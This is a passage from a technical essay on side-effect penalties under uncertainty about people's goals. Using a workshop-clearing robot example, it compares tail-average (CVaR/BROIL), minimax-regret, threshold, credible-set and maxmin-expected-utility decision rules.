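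In the upper part of this range, penalising the tail average is equivalent to penalising the expected loss with a larger weight. Only 40% of the probability belongs to goals that lose anything, so for shares above 0.4 the tail average is the expected loss divided by the share. A share of 0.475 has the same effect as a weight of 2.1 on the expected loss, which was the threshold for that penalty.

When the tail share is below 40%, the tail starts to leave out small losses. At 5%, the tools no longer count and the offcuts make up 34% of the penalty on careful clearing. Under the plain average, the two together made up 76%. Leaving out small losses can make the penalty work in cases where the average fails at every penalty weight, such as when a prototype goal has a probability of only 0.001. In that case, with a tail share of 5%, the robot clears carefully at weights between about 1.05 and 1.99.

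### Raising the probabilities

The tail average has an equivalent form that makes no mention of a tail. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes it as an expected value under the worst permitted change to the probabilities, where no outcome may become more than 1 ÷ share times as likely as before. For goals, this means

**tail average(plan) = largest expected loss under any goal distribution in which no goal has more than (its listed probability ÷ tail share)**

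At a share of 5%, the limit is a factor of 20. The largest expected loss comes from raising the most harmed goals to their limits and giving whatever probability remains to the next goal down:

| Possible goal | Listed probability | Changed probability | Contribution under quick clearing | Contribution under careful clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.001 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| Prototype | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 1 |
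| Offcuts | 0.089 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Tools | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bench | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1 | 1 | **23.56** | **4.56** |

So the robot behaves like an averaging robot that gives the prototype goal a probability of 0.20. This reweighting is useful if the designer distrusts the probabilities. With a tail share of 5%, the expected loss of careful clearing is at most 4.56 even if any of the goals is up to 20 times as likely as the designer thought. A designer who trusts the probabilities only to within a factor of ten therefore has a better reason than habit to choose a share of 10%.

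The tail average also sets a limit on harm to a single goal that is between the limits set by the average and the maximum. With a weight of 1 and a task reward of at most 10, the prototype goal can lose up to 50 points under the tail average, compared with 1,000 under the average and 10 under the maximum. The photographer's goal can lose up to 500 points under the tail average. A goal missing from the list gets no protection, because multiplying zero by 20 gives zero.

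### Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning

Brown and colleagues developed the best-known method for applying a tail average to uncertain rewards. Their agent learns a task from demonstrations. Many reward functions can explain the same demonstration, so the agent works with a probability distribution over them. Earlier methods planned either for the average reward function, which can make an agent reckless, or for the worst one, as the Lavaland robot did, which can make it too cautious. Brown and colleagues argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a vacuum cleaner can mostly ignore an unfamiliar pattern on the floor.

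Their method, BROIL, maximises a blend:

**score(policy) = b × expected performance + (1 − b) × average performance in the lower tail**

The blend b runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the agent is indifferent to risk, and at 0 it considers only the reward functions under which it does worst. (Brown and colleagues write b as λ, which is unrelated to the penalty weight.) Even a small weight on the tail can change the agent's behaviour. If the workshop robot used this blend in its penalty, with a tail share of 5% and a penalty weight of 1, it would clear carefully at every b below about 0.94.

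The agent finds the best policy with a *linear programme*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. It works as follows:

1. The agent draws N reward functions from its distribution and gives each a probability *pᵢ*.
2. It describes a policy by its *occupancies*, the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state. The policy's return under a reward function is the sum of reward times occupancy, so it is linear in the occupancies.
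3. Constraints keep the occupancies consistent with the way the surroundings work. The agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there.
4. The programme adds a threshold σ and, for each reward function, a shortfall *zᵢ* that is at least σ minus the performance under that function and at least 0.
5. It then maximises b × Σ *pᵢ* × performanceᵢ + (1 − b) × (σ − Σ *pᵢzᵢ* ÷ tail share).
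6. Dividing the occupancies of the actions in each state by their sum gives the policy, which may choose between actions at random.

Optimising value at risk in the same setting is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. Solving the linear programme for a 60-by-60 gridworld took about two minutes on a laptop, excluding the time needed to infer the distribution over reward functions. The usual inference method requires the agent to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which Brown and colleagues name as the main obstacle to using BROIL on complex tasks.

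### Return or regret

In BROIL, "performance" can mean either the policy's return or the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward function. Brown and colleagues call the second baseline regret, although it compares the agent with the demonstrator rather than with the best available plan.

One of their two experiments shows why the choice matters. The agent saw a single demonstration in a gridworld with white and red squares. The demonstrator reached the exit using only white squares, which suggested that red was worse than white but not by how much. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions that could explain the demonstration and set the tail share to 5%. An agent using the average reward function took a shortcut through the red squares. With b at 0, the regret version avoided red, but the return version still cut through one red square.

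The return version did this because some of the sampled reward functions penalised white squares too. Every long route has a low return under those functions, so they make up the tail, and the agent raises its return there by keeping its route short. Subtracting the demonstrator's return removes the penalty that both routes share. The tail then consists of functions that make red much worse than white. The lowest level of attainable value differs from the largest loss in the same way.

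Both versions did better than a worst-case method and a method that ignored risk. However, Brown and colleagues judged all the policies by the same 2,000 reward functions that BROIL used for planning. The comparison shows that the optimisation works, but it couldn't test what happens when the distribution is wrong.

The other experiment had no demonstrations. A factory has machines that age through four states, and in each state the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing costs little on average, but the distribution of its cost has a longer tail as the machine ages. The experiment used 2,000 sampled reward functions and defined the tail as the worst 1%. The agent that optimised only the average never replaced anything. The agent that optimised only the tail always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes did so in the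 two states before it. Agents that weighed both could improve the tail greatly by giving up a little expected return. The example was designed to have a long tail, so the size of this improvement is little evidence of what to expect in other tasks.

### Larger tasks

The linear programme needs a list of states and exact knowledge of how actions change them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements. Its agent improves its policy by trial and error. After each batch of attempts, the agent scores the batch under every sampled reward function, finds the functions under which it did worst, and gives those extra weight in the next update. With a tail share of 5% and b at 0.8, a reward function in the tail counts 0.8 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 times its probability, and one outside the tail counts 0.8 times. As before,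 this raises the probabilities of the worst functions, but the blend makes the increase smaller.

In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a target and could save time by crossing a grey area of uncertain value. The area was worth 5 points on average, but with a probability of 5% it was worth −500. At high values of b the robot drove straight through, at 0.45 it partly avoided the area, and at low values it went around it. The policy with b at 0, which considers only the tail, had a lower expected return and a worse tail average than the policy with b at 0.2. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, since each update at b = 0 depends on only a few reward functions.

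They also taught agents from a handful of comparisons between demonstrations. The most informative comparison is with Bayesian REX, a method that learns the same distribution over reward functions but optimises their average:

| | Tail and average blended | Average only |
|---|---|---|
| Rubbish collected by a cleaning robot | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Its steps in a forbidden area | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Steps a robot arm spent at its target | 102.0 | 94.5 |
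| Its steps in an area of unknown value | 1.7 | 13.5 |

The cleaning robot benefited because the demonstrations had left it unclear whether it was good to pick up rubbish or just to be in the white part of the room. The average reward function gave the two roughly equal weight, so a robot could score well without collecting much. Some of the other reward functions made the white area bad, and to do well under those too, a robot had to pick up rubbish. Caution therefore made this robot more useful, whereas the worst-case rule in the workshop had the opposite effect.

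In a boxing video game, the blended agent scored 23.9, and none of the five other methods scored above 1.7. These results are encouraging, but the robot arm and boxing tests used only three training runs each, and the robot arm's time at its target varied so much that the difference in the third row means little. Javed and colleagues reported the best value of b for the cleaning robot (0.8) and for boxing (0.3), but they could identify these values only because they knew the true score, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't calculate.

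### A tail over goals or over outcomes

In the workshop table, each plan has one fixed result for each goal. Real plans can also go wrong by accident, so the designer has to decide what the tail contains. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes several orders in which to calculate the tail for prediction errors. One is to average over chance within each subgroup and then take the tail over subgroups. Another is to pool all outcomes into one distribution and take its tail.

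Whether the tail covers goals or individual outcomes can change what the robot does. Suppose both ways of clearing have a 1% chance of breaking the vice on the bench, which would be a loss of 100 points to a bench user. The expected loss to the bench goal is 1 point, too low to enter the worst 5% of goals, so the tail average over goals stays at 4.56 and the robot still clears carefully. If the tail covers individual outcomes, the outcome in which the vice breaks and there is a bench user has a probability of 0.006 and falls entirely within the worst 5%. The tail average of careful clearing rises to 16.32, and the robot does nothing. The tail over goals guards against being wrong about what people want, and the tail over outcomes also guards against bad luck. A designer may want both, but the 5% refers to goals in the first case and outcomes in the second.

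Much of the recent work on tail averages applies them to something other than uncertain goals. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a language model to improve the worst fraction of its responses. A single reward model scores all of them, so a harmful response that the reward model overrates never enters the tail. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) applies a quantile to uncertainty about how the environment works and assumes that the agent knows the reward. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer, because its tail average covers uncertainty about the environment and the rewards together.

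*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also combines a tail average with an uncertain reward, but handles the reward in the opposite way. Its agent is cautious about random outcomes but optimistic about what people want. It plans with the reward parameters that give the best tail average among all those that fit the feedback so far, and a person then judges the resulting behaviour. This may be a good way to learn preferences, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to clear away somebody's prototype, because the robot would favour the plausible goals that leave it free to do so.

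For language models trained on human comparisons, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a different rule between the average and the worst case. Written for losses, it is

**combined loss = β × log(average over goals of e^(loss ÷ β))**

The rule gives the average loss when β is large and the maximum when β is near zero. In the workshop, with a penalty weight of 1, a β of 20 gives 19.5 for quick clearing and 3.2 for careful clearing, so the robot clears carefully. A β of 10 gives 54.9 and 31.4, so the robot does nothing. Because of the exponential, this rule is far more sensitive than the tail average to the size of the largest loss. β is also measured in points of loss, so changing the units means changing β too. The tail share is a probability, so it stays the same. The paper mentions pessimism based on quantiles as a possible extension.

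### From the agent's own reward to other people's goals

BROIL and its successor guard against the agent misunderstanding its task. In their setting, one hidden reward function is correct, the demonstrator knows it, and the agent tries to perform well under it. A side-effect penalty has to protect people who may have given no demonstration and whose goals differ from the task, so several parts of the method have to change.

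The designer treats the sampled reward functions as the possible goals of others. The attainable value of each goal once the agent has finished replaces the return of the agent's own policy, and a baseline such as inaction replaces the demonstrator's return. Baseline regret counts gains as well as shortfalls, so the designer also has to set negative losses to zero. Finally, the designer subtracts the tail average from a known task reward as a penalty.

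The problem is still a linear programme, at least in a small world with known dynamics. The designer can calculate in advance the loss to each goal in each possible final state. The expected loss to a goal is then linear in the occupancies, as the return was, and the threshold and the shortfalls work as before. The extra computation is one planning problem for each goal on the list, to find its attainable values.

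A demonstration of how to clear the workshop gives some evidence about what the demonstrator wants, but almost none about what a stranger wants done with their prototype. The distribution over other people's goals will therefore often be a guess, and a tail average can correct the guessed probabilities only by a limited factor.

Fairness research already uses tail averages to keep some people from losing out to others. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits Williamson and Menon (2019) with interpreting the tail average as the highest average loss to any subgroup of a given size. If the workshop has 1,000 users, a 5% share covers the 50 people who lose most: the photographer, the 10 people with prototypes and 39 of the 89 who wanted offcuts. The robot doesn't need to know who these people are. The survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) makes the same point about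 prediction, where controlling the upper tail of the losses can even out results between groups without any record of who belongs to which.

However, using a percentage has the same weakness as using the average when the population grows. With another 9,000 bench users, the worst-affected 5% are 500 people, and 100 of them lose nothing. The tail average drops to 3.16 for quick clearing and 1.26 for careful clearing, and the robot goes back to destroying prototypes. Averaging over a fixed number of people avoids this, since the worst-affected 50 stay the same however many bench users arrive.

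*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) addresses a related problem by training controllers against a group of simulated opponents and improving their average performance against the worst *k*, where *k* is a fixed number. It doesn't use only the single worst opponent because that opponent may represent a situation that hardly ever occurs, and preparing for it makes the controller worse at everything else. The same reasoning would apply to the photographer.

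### Who sets the tail share

The wide range of shares that works in the workshop, from 0.021 to 0.475, depends on the photographer's goal being very improbable. If that goal had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, with the difference taken from the bench goal, the robot would do nothing at any share below about 0.16. At a share of 0.05, the robot would do nothing once the goal's probability exceeded about 0.0028, which is less than three times the value in the table. An averaging robot would keep working up to a probability of 0.085.

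The tail average therefore changes the problem of small probabilities but does not solve it. At a 5% share, the robot protects the prototype at probabilities down to about 0.001, compared with 0.021 under the ordinary average. But a moderate overestimate of a far-fetched goal's probability is now enough to stop the robot from working. The rule separates far-fetched goals from merely rare ones only by their probabilities, since both enter the tail if the loss is large.

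Brown and colleagues let the user decide how cautious the agent should be, which is reasonable when the user is also the person harmed if the agent misunderstands the task. With side effects, the person harmed is often someone else. The owner of the workshop robot wants a clear room and would probably choose a large tail share, while a prototype's owner would choose a small one. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) has an auditor set the group weights, so at least the party being checked doesn't choose them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that in high-stakes settings, a rule for combining people's interests may need a justification from public participation or institutions, and that good predictive performance isn't enough. The tail share is a clear case of this, because measuring the workshop can't show how many of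 its worst-affected users deserve priority.

### Rare goals in a sample

An agent with a long list of goals will usually draw a sample from it, as BROIL does with its reward functions. The chance of missing a goal of probability *p* in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of drawing the goal at least once, the agent needs

**n ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − p)**

which is 299 draws for the prototype goal and 2,995 for the photographer's. A sample of 30 is therefore far too small, and no tail share can protect a goal that isn't in the sample. Dong and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the number of simulated opponents needed to come close to the worst one.

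Drawing the goal once is enough to save the prototype, because at a 5% share the goal's weight in the tail is 20 times its share of the sample. But the weight of the photographer's goal is multiplied in the same way. If that goal appears once among 299 draws, the robot treats it as more than three times as likely as it really is, which is just enough to make the robot do nothing. With 299 draws, a share of 5% and a penalty weight of 1, the robot clears carefully in about 70% of samples, does nothing in about 25% and destroys the prototype in about 5%. With the full list, it would always clear carefully.

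Brown and colleagues' 2,000 samples would almost certainly include a reward function with a probability of 0.01. They would miss one with a probability of 0.001 about 14% of the time if the draws were independent, and probably more often in practice, because their sampling method produces successive draws that tend to be similar. If the list of possible goals is short enough, the agent can avoid this problem by using every goal with its listed probability. For a longer list, it could oversample the goals that a plan might badly harm and reduce their weights to compensate, but the designer would need some idea of which goals those are before sampling starts.

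## Minimax regret and limits on which goals count

A penalty on worst-case loss gives doing nothing a score of 0, even if everyone who comes in the morning wanted a clear room. *Minimax regret* counts that missed benefit. The *regret* of a plan under a goal is how much worse the plan does than the best available plan for that goal:

**regret(plan, goal) = value of the best available plan under the goal − value of this plan under the goal**

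The robot finds each plan's largest regret over all the goals and picks the plan with the smallest one. Regret compares plans by value, which is the task reward minus the penalty weight times the loss. Value must include the task reward. If the robot compared plans by loss alone, doing nothing would be the best plan for every goal, each plan's regret for a goal would equal its loss for that goal, and the rule would be the same as minimizing worst-case loss.

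With a penalty weight of 1, the regrets in the workshop are:

| Possible goal | Best plan and its value | Quick clearing | Careful clearing | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the bench | Quick, 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Find tools in place | Quick, 9 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Use the offcuts | Quick, 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Finish the prototype | Careful, 3 | 93 | 0 | 3 |
| Photograph the room | Nothing, 0 | 90 | 92 | 0 |
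| **Largest regret** | | **93** | **92** | **10** |

Doing nothing now has a regret of 10, because somebody who only wants the bench would have been better off by that much if the robot had cleared the room quickly. But 10 is still far below the other regrets, 92 and 93, so the robot does nothing.

### How large the extreme loss can be

The result changes if the photographer has less to lose. Suppose that either way of clearing costs the photographer 9 points instead of 100. Careful clearing then has a worst-case loss of 9 and earns only 8, so a robot that penalises worst-case loss still does nothing. Under minimax regret, it clears carefully:

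| Loss to the photograph goal | Largest regret, quick | Largest regret, careful | Largest regret, nothing | Choice by regret | Choice by worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 93 | 2 | 10 | Careful | Nothing |
| 17 | 93 | 9 | 10 | Careful | Nothing |
| 100 | 93 | 92 | 10 | Nothing | Nothing |

Worst-case loss makes the robot do nothing once the photographer's loss exceeds 8, and minimax regret does so once it exceeds 18. Minimax regret therefore prevents inertness only when the extreme loss is moderate. The inertness argument shows why the improvement is limited. Suppose again that no plan earns more than *R* and that every plan except doing nothing causes a loss of at least *L* under some goal. Under that goal, an active plan is worth at most *R* − λ*L* and doing nothing is worth 0, so the active plan has a regret of at least λ*L* − *R*. Doing nothing never has a regret above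 *R*, so it has the smallest maximum regret whenever λ*L* is greater than 2*R*. The limit for worst-case loss was *R*, so minimax regret at most doubles the limit.

The limit on harm also doubles, so at a weight of 1, a listed goal can lose up to 20 points instead of 10. In the second row of the table, the robot clears carefully for a task worth 8 points, even though the photographer would lose 17.

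Lowering the penalty weight also moderates an extreme loss. With the photographer's original loss of 100, minimax regret leads to careful clearing at every weight between about 0.042 and 0.18, while worst-case loss does not lead to it at any weight.

### Goals that every plan fails

People sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximising the lowest value, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes, but the two rules give the same choice only in special cases. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain the difference with a disaster scenario in which every option does badly. A planner who minimises the highest cost chooses whichever option is slightly less bad in the disaster, even if another is much better in every other scenario. Under minimax regret, the disaster matters only to the extent that some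 options do better in it than others.

The unrepairable kiln is a small disaster of this kind, and it made a rule based on the lowest level of value useless. Adding the same constant to the value of every plan under one goal doesn't change any regret, so designers who use regret don't need a common zero point for different people's values, though they still need a common unit.

If the workshop's owner insists that the robot clear the room, quickly or carefully, both options lose 100 points under the photographer's goal. The robot then clears quickly under the worst-case rule, because quick clearing has the higher reward. Under minimax regret it clears carefully, because the largest regret is 2 for careful clearing and 93 for quick clearing, where it comes from the prototype.

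Anderson and Zachary also tried both rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, so no scenario was rare. They drew every loss at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the largest regret gave an average loss of 0.3286, about 4% lower than the 0.3429 from minimising the highest loss.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced minimax regret in 1951, called the rule based on the worst outcome "ultra-pessimistic" and stressed that minimax regret is not, according to course material from cemmap, an econometrics research centre. The workshop example supports this only in part. Minimax regret is less pessimistic about doing something useful, but it also ignores probabilities completely, so the largest regret of careful clearing is still 92 after a thousand mornings without a photographer.

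### Regan and Boutilier's game

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied minimax regret to agents with uncertain rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2009. Their agent serves one user and knows only limits on that user's reward function, such as upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state.

Regan and Boutilier describe the agent's problem as a game against an adversary. The agent picks a policy, then the adversary picks a reward function within the limits and a rival policy to maximize the rival's lead. The agent's best choice is the policy that keeps this lead smallest. If the smallest lead is δ, no other policy can beat the agent's by more than δ, whichever reward function within the limits is correct. In the workshop with a photograph loss of 9, δ is 2, so careful clearing comes within 2 points of the best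 plan for every goal on the list. This guarantee doesn't depend on probabilities, but it does require the true goal to be on the list.

The limits usually allow infinitely many reward functions, so the agent cannot check them all. Regan and Boutilier's method builds up a short list of the adversary's moves:

1. The agent finds the policy with the smallest largest regret against the moves on the list so far.
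2. The adversary searches all permitted reward functions for the one that gives this policy the highest regret.
3. If that regret is no higher than the agent's figure from the first step, the policy is optimal and the search ends. Otherwise, the adversary's move goes on the list and the agent starts again.

In the workshop with a photograph loss of 9, suppose the list starts with only the bench goal. The agent picks quick clearing, which has a regret of 0. The adversary then adds the prototype goal, under which quick clearing has a regret of 93 compared with careful clearing. With both goals on the list, the agent's best choice is careful clearing, which has a maximum regret of 2. The adversary cannot find a regret above 2, so the search ends after two rounds.

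The adversary's search is the slow part because it uses a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Regan and Boutilier found exact solutions practical only for small problems. On random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, the gap between the agent's figure and the adversary's shrank quickly in the first few rounds, so stopping early often gives a good approximation. When they let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, the error in the minimax regret averaged well under 10%, and a problem with 90 states and 10 actions took less than 3 seconds. But this shortcut can underestimate δ, which weakens the guarantee that makes the rule attractive.

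Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, sped up the search by considering only rival policies that are best for some permitted reward function, since the adversary's choice is always one of these. On problems with 3 to 7 states, this was roughly ten times as fast as the earlier exact method.

The number of such policies depends mainly on how varied the possible rewards are. When the reward depended on two features, enlarging the world from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of policies from about 3 to about 11. With 64 states, letting the reward vary in eight dimensions instead of two raised the average from about 2 to 6,116, and finding the policies in the eight-dimensional case took more than 22 hours on average. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier later acknowledged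 that the number is generally so large that it cancels much of the advantage, and they proposed improving an approximate set of policies while the agent learns more about the reward.

A side-effect penalty with a finite list of goals avoids most of this difficulty. The designer solves one planning problem per goal to find the best achievable value, then solves a single linear programme to find the policy whose largest regret across the goals is as small as possible. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives a way to check the result. The method calculates a policy's regret under one fixed model step by step, adding each action's shortfall from the best action to the expected regret from the next state onward. The amount of computation becomes a serious problem only if the list is very long or the designer describes the goals by ranges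 of rewards.

A linear programme may also return a policy that chooses at random, which can lower the largest expected regret. With the original workshop table, the best random policy does nothing on 90% of nights, clears quickly on about 7% and clears carefully on about 3%. Its largest expected regret is about 9.1 instead of 10. But on the one night in ten when the robot works, it usually destroys the prototype, so a designer who wants the guarantee to hold every night should not let the robot choose at random.

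### Rejected options that change the choice

A plan's regret depends on what else the robot could have done, so adding a plan that the robot rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the photographer loses 17 points from either way of clearing, so the robot clears carefully. It then finds a tin of clear oil and could oil the bench instead. Oiling earns 2 points and doesn't show in a photograph, but it leaves the bench sticky in the morning, so a bench user loses 5 points.

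| | Quick clearing | Careful clearing | Nothing | Oiling the bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret under the bench goal | 0 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| Regret under the prototype goal | 93 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Regret under the photograph goal | 9 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| **Largest regret with oiling available** | **93** | **11** | **10** | **13** |
| **Largest regret without it** | **93** | **9** | **10** | – |

Oiling is the best plan for the photographer, so its availability adds 2 points to the regret of every other plan under that goal. Careful clearing now has a larger maximum regret than doing nothing, so the robot does nothing instead, and it doesn't oil the bench either.

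Choices of this kind violate a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and the statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret for this reason in 1954. Expected loss and worst-case loss satisfy the condition because the robot can calculate each plan's score without looking at the other plans. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which comparing options two at a time by minimax regret produces a cycle, where *y* beats *x*, *z* beats *y* and *x* beats *z*.

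Anderson and Zachary worry most about manipulation. They prove that if an option is the single cheapest one in some scenario, somebody can always make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable new option, even if nobody chooses the new one. This matters when a public body compares bids from firms, and they note that the operator of Britain's electricity grid has used minimax regret every year to decide which network projects to start. A robot's plans usually come from its own search, so a dishonest bidder is less of a danger than the search happening to find an option that changes the robot's choice. For example, a robot that searches for a second longer may find the tin of oil and stop working as a result.

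Grouping decisions differently can also change the result. Another of Anderson and Zachary's examples has two identical projects. Skipping a project costs 0 in the first scenario and 4 in the second, while carrying it out costs 3 in the first and 0 in the second. A planner who considers each project separately carries out both, because 3 is less than 4. A planner who considers them together carries out only one, because the highest total cost is 4 for one project, 6 for both and 8 for neither. Costs and regrets are equal in this example, so the problem affects worst-case rules in general.

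One reply is that independence of irrelevant alternatives is too strict a condition for someone who has no probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove that any rule that meets this condition and uses a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets is equivalent to minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities. A designer who distrusts all probabilities and wants to use regret must therefore accept that the choice between two options can depend on which others are available. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses violations of the condition to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a person cannot express as a single set of probabilities.

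Minimax regret also meets a weaker condition, that a new option can't change the choice unless it is chosen itself or is strictly better than all the existing options in some scenario. The tin of oil could change the robot's choice because oiling was the best thing to do for the photographer. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar condition in its own account of minimax regret.

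This reply shows that the reversals follow a sensible pattern, but a designer who tests the robot in one workshop still can't be sure that it will rank the same plans the same way in another with a few more tools.

### Leaving improbable goals off the list

Another remedy is to keep the worst-case rule but ignore every goal below a *probability threshold* that the designer sets. Any threshold between 0.001 and 0.01 excludes the photographer's goal and keeps the prototype goal, so the robot clears carefully, as before.

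A threshold puts no limit on the loss for goals whose probability falls below it, so a rule meant to be cautious can take a risk that averaging over goals would avoid. Suppose the last goal in the table is changed from taking a photograph to collecting a vital medicine left on the floor. Its probability is still one in a thousand, but both ways of clearing the room throw the medicine away, for a loss of 100,000 points. With a threshold of 0.005, the robot ignores this goal, clears the room carefully and throws out the medicine. A robot that averaged over goals would leave the room uncleared, because the expected loss from this goal alone is 100 points a night.

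The photographer and the patient are equally probable, and both prevent the robot from clearing the room. They differ only in the size of their losses, which a probability threshold does not take into account.

The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the goals. The prototype goal might cover 20 different things that somebody could want to make from the prototype, each with a probability of 0.0005. If the designer lists them separately, all 20 fall below a threshold of 0.005, and the robot clears quickly. Conversely, the photographer's goal might be one of five, held by different people, that each have a probability of 0.001 and require the room exactly as it was left. If the designer lists these as a single goal, its probability is 0.005, and the robot does nothing. Splitting a goal into parts with the same losses matters only when the designer leaves goals out, because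 it doesn't change the expected loss, the tail average or the worst case over the full list.

A *credible set* partly addresses this by limiting the total probability of the goals left out. The designer adds goals from most to least probable until they cover a chosen share of the total probability, such as 95%, and then applies the worst-case rule only to those goals.

| Required coverage | Goals in the set | What the robot does |
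|---|---|---|
| 95% | Bench, tools, offcuts | Clears quickly |
| 99% | The same three and the prototype | Clears carefully |
| 99.95% | All five | Nothing |

At the conventional coverage of 95%, the prototype is lost, and the robot clears carefully only if coverage is above 98.9% and no more than 99.9%. Splitting a goal can still change what the robot does. If the 20 uses of the prototype are separate goals, each is less probable than the photographer's goal. A 99% set then contains the bench, the tools, the offcuts and the photograph but none of the uses of the prototype, so the robot does nothing.

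Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, discusses a similar shortcut in statistics, where a planner uses data to narrow down the possible states of the world and acts as if the others could not occur. He argues that planners should judge this shortcut by its performance in every state they consider possible, including those it leaves out. He also expects them to do better if they stop fixing the coverage in advance. In the workshop, the designer would calculate the losses for all five goals even if the robot plans with four. The designer would then see that careful clearing loses 100 points on the omitted goal if it is the photographer's and 100,000 if it is the patient's, and could put the patient's goal back on the list.

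Worst-case rules are very sensitive to such decisions because few goals affect the final choice. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under some conditions on the costs, at most *n* + 1 scenarios are enough to determine the minimax choice for a planner who sets *n* quantities that can vary continuously. If the robot had to choose only how much of the floor to clear, for example, at most two goals would determine its choice, however long the list was. Anderson and Zachary point out that a planner who uses minimax to avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead depend on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

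### Using many goal distributions

A designer who doesn't trust the listed probabilities can also keep every goal and consider a set of goal distributions instead of one. The robot calculates the expected loss under each distribution in the set and uses the largest:

**combined loss(plan) = largest expected loss under any goal distribution in the set**

This is the loss version of *maxmin expected utility*. It equals the ordinary expected loss when the set contains a single distribution, and the worst-case loss when the set contains every distribution over the listed goals, because one of those distributions gives the most harmed goal a probability of 1. The tail average is another special case, in which the set caps how much each goal's probability can rise.

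The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 which patterns of choice lead to this rule. They assumed that a person can rank all options consistently, that small changes don't cause jumps in the ranking, and that an option at least as good in every state ranks at least as high. They then replaced the usual independence condition of expected utility theory with two weaker ones:

- *Certainty independence.* If a person prefers one option to another, mixing both in the same proportion with the same sure outcome doesn't reverse the preference.
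- *Uncertainty aversion.* If a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The second condition accounts for a common attitude to bets. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. Choosing the colour by a fair coin toss gives a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so this person may well prefer the coin toss to either bet.

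Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices satisfy all these conditions exactly when the person acts as if ranking options by their lowest expected utility over some closed and convex set of probability distributions. A convex set includes every blend of its distributions. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, the choices determine the set uniquely. The theorem doesn't determine which set a designer should give a robot, because the set comes from preferences that the person already has.

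Unlike minimax regret, this rule never changes its ranking of two plans because a third becomes available. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player believes the probability of an event could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. Under minimax regret, the player is indifferent between three actions, but if one of them is removed, the player strictly prefers one of the other two. The paper notes that this cannot happen with maxmin expected utility. Manski also mentions a hybrid that minimises the largest expected regret over a set of distributions, but its rankings again depend on which options are available.

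A suitable set can make the robot clear carefully without any precise probabilities. Anderson and Zachary suggest limiting how likely some scenarios are relative to others, so that extreme scenarios stay in the analysis but cannot dominate it. In the workshop, suppose the designer is sure only that the bench goal is at least 12 times as likely as the photographer's. The largest expected loss of careful clearing is then 100 ÷ 13, or about 7.7, which occurs when all the probability is on those two goals. This is below the task reward of 8. Quick clearing can still have an expected loss of 100, because the designer has set no limit on the prototype goal's probability. The robot therefore clears carefully, even though the photographer's goal is still on the list.

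In the table, the bench goal is 600 times as probable as the photographer's, so a factor of 12 leaves a large margin for error. This limit works because the designer has singled out the photographer's goal as far-fetched. With thousands of goals on the list, somebody would have to make many such judgements.

### Blending the average with the worst case

The most convenient set needs only one number. The designer starts with the listed goal distribution and assumes that it is right except for a share ε of the probability, which could belong to any goals on the list. Economists and statisticians call this *ε-contamination*. Basili and Zappia (2018), in *Ellsberg's Decision Rules and Keynes's Long-Term Expectations*, trace it to a decision rule that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, and they read ε as a measure of how little somebody trusts a probability estimate. The largest expected loss over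 this set has a simple formula:

**combined loss = (1 − ε) × expected loss + ε × worst-case loss**

Here ε is the worst-case share. It looks like a dial that a designer could turn gradually from the average to the maximum, with sensible compromises in between. In the workshop, with a penalty weight of 1, there are none:

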